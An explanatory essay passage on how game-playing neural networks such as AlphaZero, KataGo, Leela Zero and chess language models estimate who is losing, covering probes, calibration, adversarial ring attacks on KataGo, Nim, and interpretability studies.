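The researchers took their concepts from the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety, mobility and threats, and added 116 functions of their own. They calculated these for positions from 100,000 recorded human games. Each probe predicted one concept from one of 20 layers in AlphaZero's network, each with 16,384 numbers. The probe multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results, and a penalty drove most of the weights to zero.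 This was meant to keep the probe from doing the chess analysis itself. The researchers trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others.

They scored most of the probes by

*r*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

As controls, the researchers trained the same kind of probe to predict concepts from the raw board, and to predict random numbers instead of a concept. If a probe predicts a concept much better from a later layer than from the board, the network has done some of the computation needed to extract that concept.

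Early in training, Stockfish's total score could hardly be predicted from the network's layers. Accuracy started to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. By 64,000 steps, *r*<sup>2</sup> was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, so the squared errors were less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. Many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run developed similarly.

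A readable concept may have no connection with the value head's output, so the researchers ran a separate test. They fitted a formula that predicts the value head's output from the concepts,

predicted *v* = tanh(*w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>6</sub>*c*<sub>6</sub> + *b*),

where *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>6</sub> are six of Stockfish's scores on a common scale and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. They repeated the fit for each saved network and watched the weights change.

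| Training steps | What predicts the value head's output |
|---|---|
| from about 16,000 | material |
| from about 32,000 | also king safety, threats and mobility |
| late in training | also control of space, with a comparatively low weight |

A similar fit using only the numbers of pieces gave piece values that settled close to the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps. Without human games or a table of piece values, AlphaZero's network had learned roughly the values that Shannon wrote into his formula by hand.

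Kramnik's judgement of the games supports this order. Before he saw the measurements, he reviewed 100 games from each pairing of successive versions. He found that the 16,000-step version valued pieces only crudely, and that the 32,000-step version won by exploiting this. The 32,000-step version in turn underestimated the 64,000-step version's attacks on its king. King safety starts to affect the output at about 32,000 steps, but his comments suggest that the network needed much longer to evaluate it accurately.

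The researchers acknowledge that their measurements have limits. A probe shows only a correlation, so the network may rely on something that merely accompanies the human concept. For example, king safety in the fitted formula could stand in for another property of dangerous positions. The probes also find only concepts that somebody thought to define. The largest disagreements with Stockfish show how this can matter. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's reading favored White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search will check them. AlphaZero's network apparently takes some of them into account before any search.

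A similar order of development in Leela Chess Zero would be stronger evidence, since other people built that engine using similar methods. But Jenner et al. and Sandmann et al. analysed how already trained Leela networks process a position, so their results don't show when in training a concept appeared.

### How much of the estimate nobody designed

The programs differ in how much their designers told them about positions, and in what training compares the estimate with.

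| Program | Information about the position | What training compares the estimate with |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | 38 hand-written terms and a fixed piece-advantage term | a later score from search |
| TD-Gammon, raw-board version | number of checkers at each location | the next estimate, and finally the result |
| TD-Gammon, master-level version | the same, plus hand-made features | the next estimate, and finally the result |
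| AlphaGo's value network | the stones, plus features such as possible captures and ladders | the result of a game between copies of the policy network |
| AlphaZero | pieces, side to move, castling rights, repetitions and move counts | the result of a self-play game with search |

Each program's designers decided that it would have an evaluation and chose what to train it on. AlphaZero's designers gave it a value head, which learns to predict results because the first term of the loss penalises prediction errors. They also had the program turn the board around when Black is to move, so the value always refers to the side whose turn it is. If they had recorded wins as −1 and losses as +1, the same training would have produced a program that plays chess to lose, as in Samuel's give-away checkers.

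Over time, designers left programs to learn more about which positions deserve a low estimate. Samuel's program could only choose among properties he had thought of, and AlphaGo's designers still pointed out captures and ladders. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games that a missing rook or an exposed king usually leads to defeat. That is a substantial thing to learn without anyone describing losing positions to it, but AlphaZero was still designed to estimate whether it was losing. Networks that were never trained to predict the result are better candidates for programs that developed this estimate without being designed to.

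## Checking the estimate against what happens

Training pushes AlphaZero's value head towards the average result of its own games, but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. The usual check is calibration. A tester collects positions from many games, sorts them by the program's stated chance of winning, and counts how many the program went on to win. Here is an invented example without draws:

| Stated chance of winning | Positions | Wins expected | Wins observed |
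|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 27 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 58 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 71 |

The program won 11 of the 100 positions rated 10%. Chance easily explains the difference from the expected 10, since the standard deviation for 100 independent games is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. In the bottom row, the program lost 29 games when its estimates implied 10, an excess of more than six standard deviations. A tester who checked only the low ratings would find them accurate and miss the excess losses in the rows with high ratings.

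The positions should come from separate games, as they did in the training data for AlphaGo's value network. It also matters who plays the games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's, but trained on human games, was better at predicting the results of professional games, although AlphaGo Zero played much better Go.

### Turning pawns into percentages

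Stockfish's developers fit a curve that converts its search score into probabilities. They take recent games between versions of nearly equal strength and record each position's score, the material left on the board, and the result of the game. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces the developers' note on their update of 1 September 2026, which used 109 million positions from 2 million games, and half of those positions came from drawn games.

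The model consists of two logistic curves, which are S-shaped and run from 0 to 1. For a score *v* in Stockfish's internal units,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>(*a* − *v*)/*b*</sup>),

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>(*a* + *v*)/*b*</sup>),

and the rest is the chance of a draw. The number *a* is the score at which the chance of winning reaches 50%, and *b* determines how gradually the curve rises. Both depend on the material of the two sides together. The *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* counts the material with Shannon's piece values, leaving out the kings, which gives 78 for a full board. If *m* is the material divided by 58, the current formulas are

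*a* = −142.721 *m*<sup>3</sup> + 372.352 *m*<sup>2</sup> − 340.711 *m* + 415.235,

*b* = 5.938 *m*<sup>3</sup> + 15.613 *m*<sup>2</sup> − 30.578 *m* + 69.639.

With 58 points of material, *a* is about 304 and *b* about 61, and a score of 304 appears on the screen as 1.00. The curves then give these probabilities:

| Evaluation on screen | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
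| −0.50 | under 0.1% | 92.4% | 7.5% |
| −1.00 | under 0.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −1.50 | under 0.1% | 7.5% | 92.5% |

Within a single "pawn", the forecast goes from an almost certain draw to an almost certain loss. The update also changed the size of that pawn, which used to be 385 internal units. A score that used to appear as about −0.78 now appears as −1.00. The developers changed only the displayed numbers, so Stockfish plays exactly as before.

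These percentages agree with the games because the developers chose *a* and *b* to make them agree. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) describes the first version of the model, which matched its games best between 5% and 95%. The curve's slope varies with the players' rating, according to course notes from the University at Buffalo. Fitting a curve can correct an evaluation's scale, but not its ranking of positions. If Stockfish scores a hopeless position higher than a safe one with the same material, the hopeless position also gets the better percentages.

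Michel, in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a discussion among chess programmers, describes two things that such percentages could mean. They could be the results of the engine playing itself many times from the same position, although something would have to make the games differ. Or they could be the results from a whole class of similar positions, which is roughly Stockfish's method. Michel points out that the percentages then depend on which features define the class and which games are counted. Suppose that two positions have the same material and a score of −1.00, but Black can close the board and hold a draw in one, while nothing stops White's attack in the other. Stockfish would show Black a 50% chance of losing in both.

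### Playing on after the program would have resigned

AlphaGo Zero's developers had to check the program's low estimates during training, because they let it resign games it judged lost to save computing time. They turned off resignation in 10% of the self-play games and had the program play these to the end, so that they could count false positives, the games it would have resigned but could have won. The training system automatically adjusted the resignation threshold to keep false positives below 5%. The AlphaZero chess run described earlier also turned off resignation, in 20% of its games.

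AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round of training, so about 2,500 of them continued regardless of the estimate. Suppose one side's estimate fell below the resignation threshold in 2,000 of these games, and that side still won 80 of them. That would be 4% of the games in which it would have resigned, or 3.2% of all 2,500. It is unclear from the description which of these shares had to stay below 5%, but both would.

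The check only detects games in which the program wrongly predicted a loss. If a side loses without its estimate ever falling below the threshold, the game doesn't count as an error, so a program that rated every position at 90% would have no false positives. Changing the threshold also doesn't improve the estimate. It only makes a program that is too pessimistic resign at a lower estimate. Because both sides were copies of AlphaGo Zero, a weakness that the program couldn't exploit in its opponent would rarely affect the results.

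### Move 79 against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo was slow to detect that it was losing its fourth game against Lee Sedol. It answered Lee's move 78 with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of the team that designed AlphaGo, wrote on Twitter that the program had thought it was doing well after this mistake on move 79 and had only realised the error on move 87. He then explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant "just [...] the output of #AlphaGo value net", which was around 70% at move 79 and plunged at move 87 (NPR, 2016).

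AlphaGo had the odd-numbered moves, so it made four moves before the estimate fell. Losing one game after an estimate of 70% is no evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated program should lose three in ten such games. The evidence for an error is Hassabis's judgement that move 79 was already a mistake, together with the long delay before the estimate dropped. AlphaGo may have made its position worse during that delay, so these figures alone don't show how wrong the 70% was.

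The version that played Lee had a value network trained on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. Its 70% estimate was therefore for a game between two copies of AlphaGo. If a copy would rarely have found Lee's move or followed it up well, the estimate could have been reasonable for those games but much too high against Lee.

### How an attack beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors by training programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The attacking programs learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and their search used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

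The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. In Go, the game ends when both players pass, and the rules in force then gave the attacker more points. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and trained another attack against the modified program. The new attack gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. It also works against KataGo without the modification, at any amount of search they tried. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search:

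| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacking program loses to amateurs at ordinary Go. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

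In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game. It often didn't fall until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. If it gives itself 70% and loses, the error is −ln 0.3 = 1.2, and if it gives itself 99% and loses, the error is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. In games that the attack won, the average error was higher than in ordinary self-play for most of the game. It came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

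Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, analyses a typical game on the attack's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's estimate was above 90% by move 9, and a strong human player would also have had a large advantage in that position. From move 20 the attacker formed a small group that looked dead. From move 74 it began using that group to surround KataGo, which gradually formed a ring around the group. Up to move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might find, and would have won by a huge margin. After that the ring was lost, but KataGo played on without reacting to the danger, and after another 109 moves it had lost by 83.5 points.

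In a different game, KataGo had 4,096 visits per move and its estimate jumped back and forth:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The attacker captured the ring on move 273, and KataGo's estimate then stayed below 1% until the end. These swings occurred during a ko fight, in which the players could capture back and forth but the rules forbid recapturing at once. A player's actual chances can change from one move to the next in a ko fight, but Wang and colleagues found that the attacker's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

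The attacker's value head had an advantage in predicting how this pairing would end because it had learned from the results of games against KataGo, while KataGo's had learned from games between copies of KataGo. In Pelrine's game, a high estimate before move 189 matched the position, since good play would still have won, but it was much too high against this opponent. After move 189, a high estimate was wrong about the position too.

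### Circular groups

In Go, connected stones of one colour are captured or survive together. A group is captured if the opponent fills every empty point next to it. It is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The groups that KataGo misjudges form a closed loop, which rarely happens in normal games.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this kind can't reliably judge whether such a ring is alive. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points of the board. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports his proposal that the network may have learned a local procedure for judging groups that fails on larger ones. As an invented example, suppose a procedure passes counts of eyes between neighbouring stones and adds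 them up. One could design it to count each eye once in a branching group, but in a ring, the count for one eye can travel all the way round and be added again as if there were a second eye.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's hidden states for a position containing a ring with those for the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. The states were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (sets of numbers covering the whole board) differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results are some evidence of where the network handles rings, but they don't show what it calculates there.

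To test whether the local procedure of a convolutional network explains the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top human players with enough search. The original attack, which wasn't trained against this program, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits, but a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause of the vulnerability, and they consider self-play training a likely cause.

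Self-play could preserve the weakness because both players share it. If neither side recognises that a ring can die, neither tries to capture it, and the player with the high estimate seldom loses. KataGo's estimate of 99% might then be roughly right for games between copies of itself, even in some positions where an amateur would see a win for the opponent.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without retraining, the attack won 6.1% of its games against the independently trained Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which was also independently trained. Pelrine learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

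### More search

More search made KataGo's judgement of the decisive positions more accurate, and the attack's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at 10 million. But 10 million visits take more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer. The attack's website lists positions from five games in which KataGo still failed to find the right move after a billion visits.

Search helps if it reaches the capture, or at least a position that the network rates correctly. Until then, the value head rates the ring as safe at the end of each line, and search averages these ratings. The policy makes this harder because it determines which moves search tries first, and a network that rates the ring as safe may give a low probability to the move that prevents the capture. In Berliner's example, the bishop was lost just beyond the depth of the search, and searching a few moves deeper would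 have revealed the loss. With a ring, KataGo can search further ahead and still rely on evaluations that contain the same mistake.

### Defences against the attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games against KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack further, and it won again with a slightly different version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later networks and also tried defences of their own:

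| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | ring | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position stops it from capturing one in return. This revives a dead group of the attacker's stones. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed.

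For the last row, Tseng and colleagues trained attacker and defender in turn. Each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers if it had at least 16 visits. The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but the final defender still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker, even with 65,536 visits. A separate attack, which used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

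The successful rings differed in size, in location and in the shape of the attacker's stones inside them. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one version gave the network little protection against the next. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computation. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. The newest KataGo network in their study dates from May 2024, so these results don't establish how 2026 networks would do.

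### Nim, where the true value is known

Nobody can compute the true value of an ordinary position in full-sized Go, so the claim that KataGo was lost after move 189 relies on expert analysis. In Nim, players can work out the true value by hand. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The method is to write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can force a win.

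For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three counts are odd, so the player to move can win. The winning move takes seven counters from the heap of nine. This leaves two, which is 0010 in binary, so the counts become 0, 2, 2 and 4.

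In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They counted the value network as correct if it gave a positive number for a won position and a negative number for a lost one. Its accuracy reached 90% with five heaps and a little over 60% with six. With seven it stayed close to 50%, which they compare to random guessing.

The 90% accuracy for five heaps is weak evidence that the network recognises losses. By the binary rule, only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that called every position won would also be 90% accurate without ever detecting a loss. With six and seven heaps, only 7.5% and 6.4% of positions are lost. If the 10,000 test positions were an even sample of all positions, calling every position won would have scored over 92% in both cases, far above what the networks achieved.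 Accuracy on lost positions alone is needed to tell whether a program recognises losses.

The five-heap program also made the opposite mistake to KataGo's. In the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, its policy gave 97.4% probability to taking eight counters from the heap of 9, which loses. The value network correctly rated the result −0.99 for the program. It also rated the policy's next three moves between −0.74 and −0.88, and all three do lose. Because search tried the winning move only about nine times in about 4.2 million simulations, the average over those simulations would indicate an almost certain loss, even though the position is won.

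Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to parity, whether a count is odd or even. In chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning. In Nim, a player who can see all but one of the heaps may still have no indication, and removing a single counter can turn a won position into a lost one. As a control, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and the player with more counters won. A network with the same design learned the right strategy for that game within ten rounds of training.

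The comparison with true values may be a somewhat unfair test of the seven-heap network. The network rated the position after every possible first move close to 0, the value for an even chance. Its training games were between players whose moves were often little better than random, and for such players most early positions may really offer nearly even chances. The output could then be a fair estimate of the expected result but contain almost no information about the true value.

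### Rare positions in a good average

A program can be well calibrated overall and still fail completely in one kind of position. Suppose KataGo gives itself a 99% chance of winning in each of 10,000 positions and wins 9,900 of those games. Suppose also that 50 of the positions contain a ring that is already lost, and KataGo loses all 50. It wins 9,900 of the other 9,950, or 99.5%. Its estimate is 99 percentage points too high in every position with a lost ring, but the calibration table shows no error. The error would appear in the table only if these rings became common, as they do when an attacker deliberately creates them.

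Zhou and Riis make a related distinction between a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering the game towards positions it handles well, and an expert, which finds the right move in any legal position. KataGo's results in ordinary games are evidence of its strength in the positions those games produce. Its opponents in those games, including copies of itself, had no reason to build a ring.

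Testing whether a program recognises a loss requires positions that seldom occur in its normal games and a way to establish the result without relying on the program. Changing one thing at a time also helps. If breaking a doomed ring with a single stone saves it, the estimate should rise sharply. If changing the shape of the attacker's stones inside the ring doesn't affect the capture, the estimate should stay low. Wang and colleagues used the single-stone change to compare hidden states, and Tseng and colleagues found that new shapes inside the ring were enough to defeat programs that had learned to handle the old ones. Those programs had learned to avoid losing to particular rings, but not to tell in general when a ring is lost.

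## Looking for an estimate in networks that were not asked for one

A network trained only to predict moves does not output an expected result, but a probe of its hidden state may still find an estimate of who is losing. A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned, so its accuracy is weak evidence of such an estimate until simpler explanations have been tested.

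### How to probe for "losing"

The researcher starts by choosing a label for each position. Labels taken from recorded results train the probe to predict the expected result for the people who played those games, while labels from a tablebase train it to predict the true value. The label's point of view can also affect whether the probe works. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that simple probes could read the board from chess models only when researchers labelled pieces as belonging to the side to move or its opponent, rather than to White or Black. A search for "White is losing" might therefore miss an estimate that a search for "the side to move is losing" would find.

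The next step is to train the probe. A linear probe, the kind used on AlphaZero, can turn its weighted sum of the hidden state *h* into a probability:

P(side to move loses) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>).

The researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* on one set of games and measures the accuracy on another, without changing the network. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A powerful probe may work out the concept by itself, while a simple one may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form, as Pálsson and Björnsson explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They probed the neural network that Stockfish now uses to evaluate positions. To find out how much a concept mattered, they also trained versions of the network without any positions containing it, and let these versions play. They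 deliberately included one concept that they expected to be irrelevant, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. They conclude that the accuracy of a linear probe is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance.

Researchers should then train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Such a copy still carries some information about the board, so part of the probe's success may have nothing to do with the network's training. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that a probe on Leela Chess Zero predicted the third move of a puzzle's solution with 92% accuracy, compared with only 15% for probes on a randomly initialised copy.

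Beating an untrained network is a weak test, though. The probe also has to outperform predictions made from simple facts about the position, the obvious one in chess being material. The last step is a causal test, in which the researcher changes the hidden state in the direction the probe has found. This can also go wrong. Pálsson and Björnsson cite work in which researchers used probes to remove a concept from a network, but failed to remove all of it and sometimes destroyed other useful information.

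### A probe that only counts pieces

In this invented example, someone probes a chess network for whether the side to move went on to win. The test uses 1,000 positions from separate games, none of which ended in a draw. One side has more material in 600 positions, and material is level in the other 400. The side to move won half the games in each group. Predicting from the material count alone means picking the side with more material to win, and guessing when material is level.

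| Correct predictions | Unequal material (600) | Level material (400) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 541 | 209 | 750 |
| Probe on an untrained copy | 380 | 200 | 580 |
| Material count alone | 540 | 200 | 740 |

The probe is right 75% of the time on the trained network and 58% on the untrained copy. This difference doesn't show that the network learned to estimate who is losing, because the material count alone is right 74% of the time. In the 400 positions where material is level, the probe is right 209 times, compared with an expected 200 from guessing. Chance easily explains this, since the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. If the probe had been right in 260 of these positions, it would have found something besides material.

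Linear probes are especially prone to this problem. If a probe can read off which piece stands on each square, another probe can add up those readings with a weight for each piece and reconstruct something like Shannon's piece count, even if the network never computed one. It can also value the same piece differently on different squares. Chess programmers call this a piece-square table, and it works reasonably well, as *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) mentions in passing. A linear probe trained directly on the board is therefore a tougher comparison than the material count. A probe trained on the network's hidden state would have to outperform it to suggest that the network computes its own estimate.

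### OpenAI Five's decoded chances of winning

OpenAI Five, a program from OpenAI, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to invade each other's base. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained probes with several layers, which they called hidden state decoders, on the program's hidden state to predict such things as future kills, the future destruction of buildings, and the team's chance of winning.

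The program trained on 34-second slices of games that last 40 minutes on average, so the result was usually still unknown when a slice ended. The decoder used its own prediction at that point as the label for earlier moments in the slice, much as TD-Gammon learned from its next estimate.

Raiman and colleagues then replayed the first game of the program's April 2019 match against OG, the world champions, using versions of the network saved at different points in training. The estimates of the chance of winning decoded from early versions were less confident. With later versions, the curves increasingly resembled the one from the version that had played the match.

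This suggests that training gradually put information about winning into the hidden state. But the curves converge on the final version's curve, which may not be accurate. Checking this would require measuring calibration over many games. It would also help to compare the decoders' forecasts with forecasts based on something like each team's wealth, since a decoder with several layers could work out a forecast from that. Raiman and colleagues decode the hidden state without editing it, so the win curves don't show whether the program used this information.

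Even a perfect win forecast from the decoders would be weak evidence of an unplanned estimate, because OpenAI Five's designers had asked for a closely related number, though not for the win probability itself. They trained the system with an actor-critic method, in which one part chooses actions and another, the value function, estimates future rewards. Those rewards included destroying towers and winning the game. The training discounted future rewards by a factor of 1 − 1/6300 per step. Each step lasted about 0.13 seconds, so a reward 14 minutes away still counted 37% as much as an immediate one.

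The networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero have the same drawback, since they also learned from game results.

### Leela Zero's checkerboards

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program closely modelled on AlphaGo Zero, also has a value head. Nobody designed the way its network stores the estimate. Du worked out how it does so by reading the weights of the value head, without a probe.

Before the value head, the network has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The value head combines these channels into one 19 × 19 grid of numbers, then calculates 256 features from it. Six of these features raise the final estimate, 49 lower it, and the other 201 have practically no effect. The six that raise it draw on points arranged like the squares of one colour on a checkerboard, and the 49 that lower it draw on the same pattern shifted by one column. Evidence for the player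 to move is therefore stored on different points from evidence against, whatever stones are there.

Checkerboard patterns are a well-known problem in image networks, where researchers have traced them to design features that Leela Zero doesn't have. Du doesn't explain what causes them in Leela Zero.

Because of this pattern, a probe that averages the value board over all its points could miss the estimate, but a linear probe with a separate weight for each point could find it. Averaging would mix the evidence for the player with the evidence against.

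Du used a similar discovery to make a prediction. The network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing, and a closer look at the weights suggested that one of four equivalent boards, identical except for rotation and reflection, should make a pass more likely. The pass probability on that board was two to three times as high as on the other three. The checkerboards affect the value output, because the value head reads it from them. They may or may not affect the choice of move, since the policy head uses the same 256 channels, but what it takes from them can't be determined from the value head's weights.

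### Having a concept and using it in Hex

In Hex, players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two edges of the board wins. A basic pattern is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style program. They tested separately whether the network represents a concept and whether the program can use it.

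For the first test, Lovering and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,500 boards per concept. Some boards contained the pattern, and others had the same stones scattered around. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. This preserved the information but separated neighbouring cells, so the patterns no longer meant anything in Hex. They counted only a probe's gain in accuracy over this control.

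The second test used 100 boards per concept on which the opponent attacks the pattern. The program wins if it makes the right replies and loses otherwise.

By the end of training, the program used all the helpful patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. Probes detected these less accurately, and the program still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that wasting a move may make no difference in training as long as the result stays the same.

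Play also started to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The researchers attribute this to search finding the right moves first, with the network then learning the concepts by imitating the search. So a program can behave as if it had a concept before a probe can detect that concept in its network.

Lovering and colleagues didn't change the hidden state in these two tests, and they say they haven't shown that a failure to recognise a pattern causes a failure to use it. A more general rule, interrupting the opponent's nearly finished chain, could also solve all their boards. Similarly, finding a readable estimate of "losing" and sensible play in bad positions would not show that one causes the other.

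### A chess model that learned only from moves

Nobody trained move-only models to estimate results, so they avoid the main weakness of the evidence from OpenAI Five and Leela Zero. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two of them on 16 million games from the chess server Lichess. The networks have the same design as a language model and read each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", learning to predict the next character. They receive neither a board nor the rules.

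The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying memorized games.

Karvonen trained linear probes to read what stands on each square and whether White's player was rated below 1550 or above 2050.

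| Network | Contents of a square | Player's rating group |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The untrained networks do fairly well on the board, probably because much of it is predictable. Many squares are empty, and early in the game most pieces are where they started. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* leaves out pieces on their starting squares because their locations can be guessed fairly well from how far the text has got. In that paper, a linear probe's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when these pieces and empty squares were left out, so predictable squares don't explain the probe's success.

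Karvonen then edited the hidden state, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. If the network relies on this information, it should now play as if the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. It wasn't perfectly precise, because it also made other pawns less distinct in the probe's readings.

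For player skill, Karvonen averaged the hidden state over 2,000 games between strong players, did the same for weak players, and took the difference. Adding or subtracting a skill direction changed how well the larger network played against Stockfish:

| Start of the game | Unedited | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 69.6% won | 72.3% won | 11.9% won |
| after 20 random moves | 16.7% won | 43.2% won | 5.9% won |

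A plausible explanation for the large improvement after random moves is that the network imitates whoever seems to be playing, and people who open with random moves are usually weak. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* reports that the probe classified 99.4% of players as weak in games that began with random moves, which supports this explanation. The network can therefore play worse because the game looks like a weak player's, even if the position is fine. Anyone looking for an estimate of losing in such a network has to check that they haven't found an estimate of the player's skill instead.

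### Whether networks use the boards that probes read

Karvonen's edits are direct evidence that his networks use the board. A larger study, Balogh and Jelasity's *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), reaches a less favourable conclusion. They trained 24 chess models on different sets of games, then tried to make them play illegal moves, using an attacker that played White and made only legal moves.

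One attacker chose the move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Another chose the move that maximized the probe's error in reading the board. If the network based its moves on the board that the probe reads, increasing that error should also produce illegal moves. The table shows how often White succeeded against two networks trained only to predict moves. Games against the first began with moves from its training data, and games against the second began with 20 random moves.

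| How White chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|
| to make an illegal reply likely | 97.2% | 66.7% |
| at random | 67.3% | 24.4% |
| to mislead the probe | 54.1% | 8.0% |

Misleading the probe was less effective at forcing illegal moves than playing at random. When it did force one, errors in the decoded board usually didn't explain the move. For the Lichess network, in games that began with moves from its training data, only 19.3% of these illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board. The network played the rest even though they were illegal on that board too. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of their models.

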